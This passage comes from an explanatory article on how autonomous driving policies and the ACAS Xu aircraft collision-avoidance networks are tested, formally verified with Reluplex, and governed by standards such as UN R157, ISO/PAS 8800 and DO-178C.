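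On the tracks, a real car reacted to virtual traffic. Nobody could run 25 million track tests, so the track figures for normal traffic must have been calculated. The best check on the method is the short motorway simulation, where Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in normal traffic and got the same crash rate as with their method, within the experiment's precision.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the model of normal driving. If real drivers make a particular dangerous move twice as often as the model assumes, the crashes it causes should count twice as much. The estimate leaves out crashes that involve anything missing from the model, and this study covered other vehicles and road layouts but not weather. Still, the method suits policies that change often, because traffic trained against one policy also worked on a second without further training. Testing was again about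 1,000 times faster than in normal traffic.

### Proofs for aircraft

Testing can only sample the possible situations, while formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input within a stated range. Aircraft collision avoidance is a good example because a few numbers describe an encounter between two aircraft.

ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, with a large cost for a near collision and smaller costs for unnecessary advice. They also wrote down the probabilities of how the aircraft would move, so the computer didn't have to learn by trial and error. It could work out the value of each action a in each state s directly:

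Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

The sum covers all possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for a near collision and 0.01 for advising a turn. If the risk of a near collision is 2% without advice and 0.1% with a turn, giving no advice has a value of −0.02 and advising a turn has a value of −0.011, so the system advises a turn. If the risk without a turn is only 0.5%, giving no advice is better. The computer repeats this calculation over a grid of states until the values settle, then stores them in a table. The resulting advice is optimal for the model, apart from errors due to the grid, but not necessarily for real aircraft.

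For ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, the table took up more than 2 gigabytes. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce its scores in less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

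Engineers can look up any entry in a table, but they can't inspect every possible input to a network. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a solver that can check a network over a whole range of inputs. For example, it can search for an input that makes the network select "no turn" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. If it can rule out every input in that range, it has proved that the network never selects "no turn" in that situation.

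This is possible because each unit in the network computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. The unit is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output of z. Once the solver has fixed every unit as on or off, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which are easy to solve. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations, so the solver has to rule out most of them without trying each one. For example, if z = 2x − y + 1, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 2, then z lies between 1 and 5. Since z is always positive, the unit is always on, and the solver can skip every combination in which it is off.

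Reluplex proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, ran out of time on others and found inputs that violated some. Each proof covers only a single decision. To prove that two aircraft won't collide, a solver also has to model their movements through the whole encounter, and the proof depends on accurate sensors.

### Why cameras make proofs harder

An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers as input, while a one-megapixel colour image contains 3 million. Driving networks are also much larger. KE:SAI's has 68 million parameters, about 5,000 times as many as a single ACAS Xu network.

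Writing down the property to be proved is even harder. "The other aircraft is less than 2 km away" is a range of distances, but no simple range of pixel values means "a pedestrian is ahead". A solver can sometimes prove that small changes in brightness won't alter a network's response to one photograph, but that is little evidence of how the network will respond to a different pedestrian in the rain.

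A policy that receives a list of objects, as in Gigaflow, avoids this problem, but a proof would have to assume that the list is correct and include a model of how dozens of other road users might react. Safety filters don't require analysing the network, but they depend on the same kinds of assumption. Feng and colleagues suggest that formal methods could complement their testing by identifying the critical moments.

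### What rules and standards require

Road-vehicle rules mostly concern how the finished vehicle behaves, regardless of how developers trained its software. Kusano and colleagues describe two kinds of target in ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard for scenario tests. A developer can set an upper limit on how often dangerous behaviour occurs, or require the car to prevent any accident that a competent and careful human driver could prevent.

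UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021 for automated lane keeping, uses the second approach. Its guidance includes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. That is a quarter of a second faster than Schumann and colleagues' simulated driver in the example above, so at 15 m/s the car travels almost 4 metres less before braking. In ioplus' *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human*, Arkady Zgonnikov, who worked on the Schumann model, suggests that it could help regulators set clear and measurable requirements for manufacturers. Waymo says it is working with regulators and the standards body SAE to agree on such models.

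These targets apply to a policy trained by reinforcement learning as they do to any other software, but they don't cover whether its reward was sensible or its simulator realistic. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects an approved system. That is relevant to retraining, though the regulation doesn't specify how much new evidence a retrained network needs. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the regulator can order a recall if it later finds a defect.

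ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification from 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers who follow it must justify their training data as well as their tests. This is easier for a network trained on labelled photographs than for a policy that generates its own data by driving. Developers of such a policy would need to justify the reward, the simulator and the simulated traffic in a similar way, because together these determine the data it learns from.

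Aviation authorities usually want evidence of safety before an aircraft flies. Under DO-178C, the established software standard, developers are expected to trace code back to written requirements, which they can't do for the weights of a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance for machine learning in 2024, but it did not yet cover reinforcement learning. A developer who wanted approval for a reward-trained policy under that guidance would have had to agree with the agency on extra evidence, or put the safety-critical decisions in a conventional program that could override the policy.
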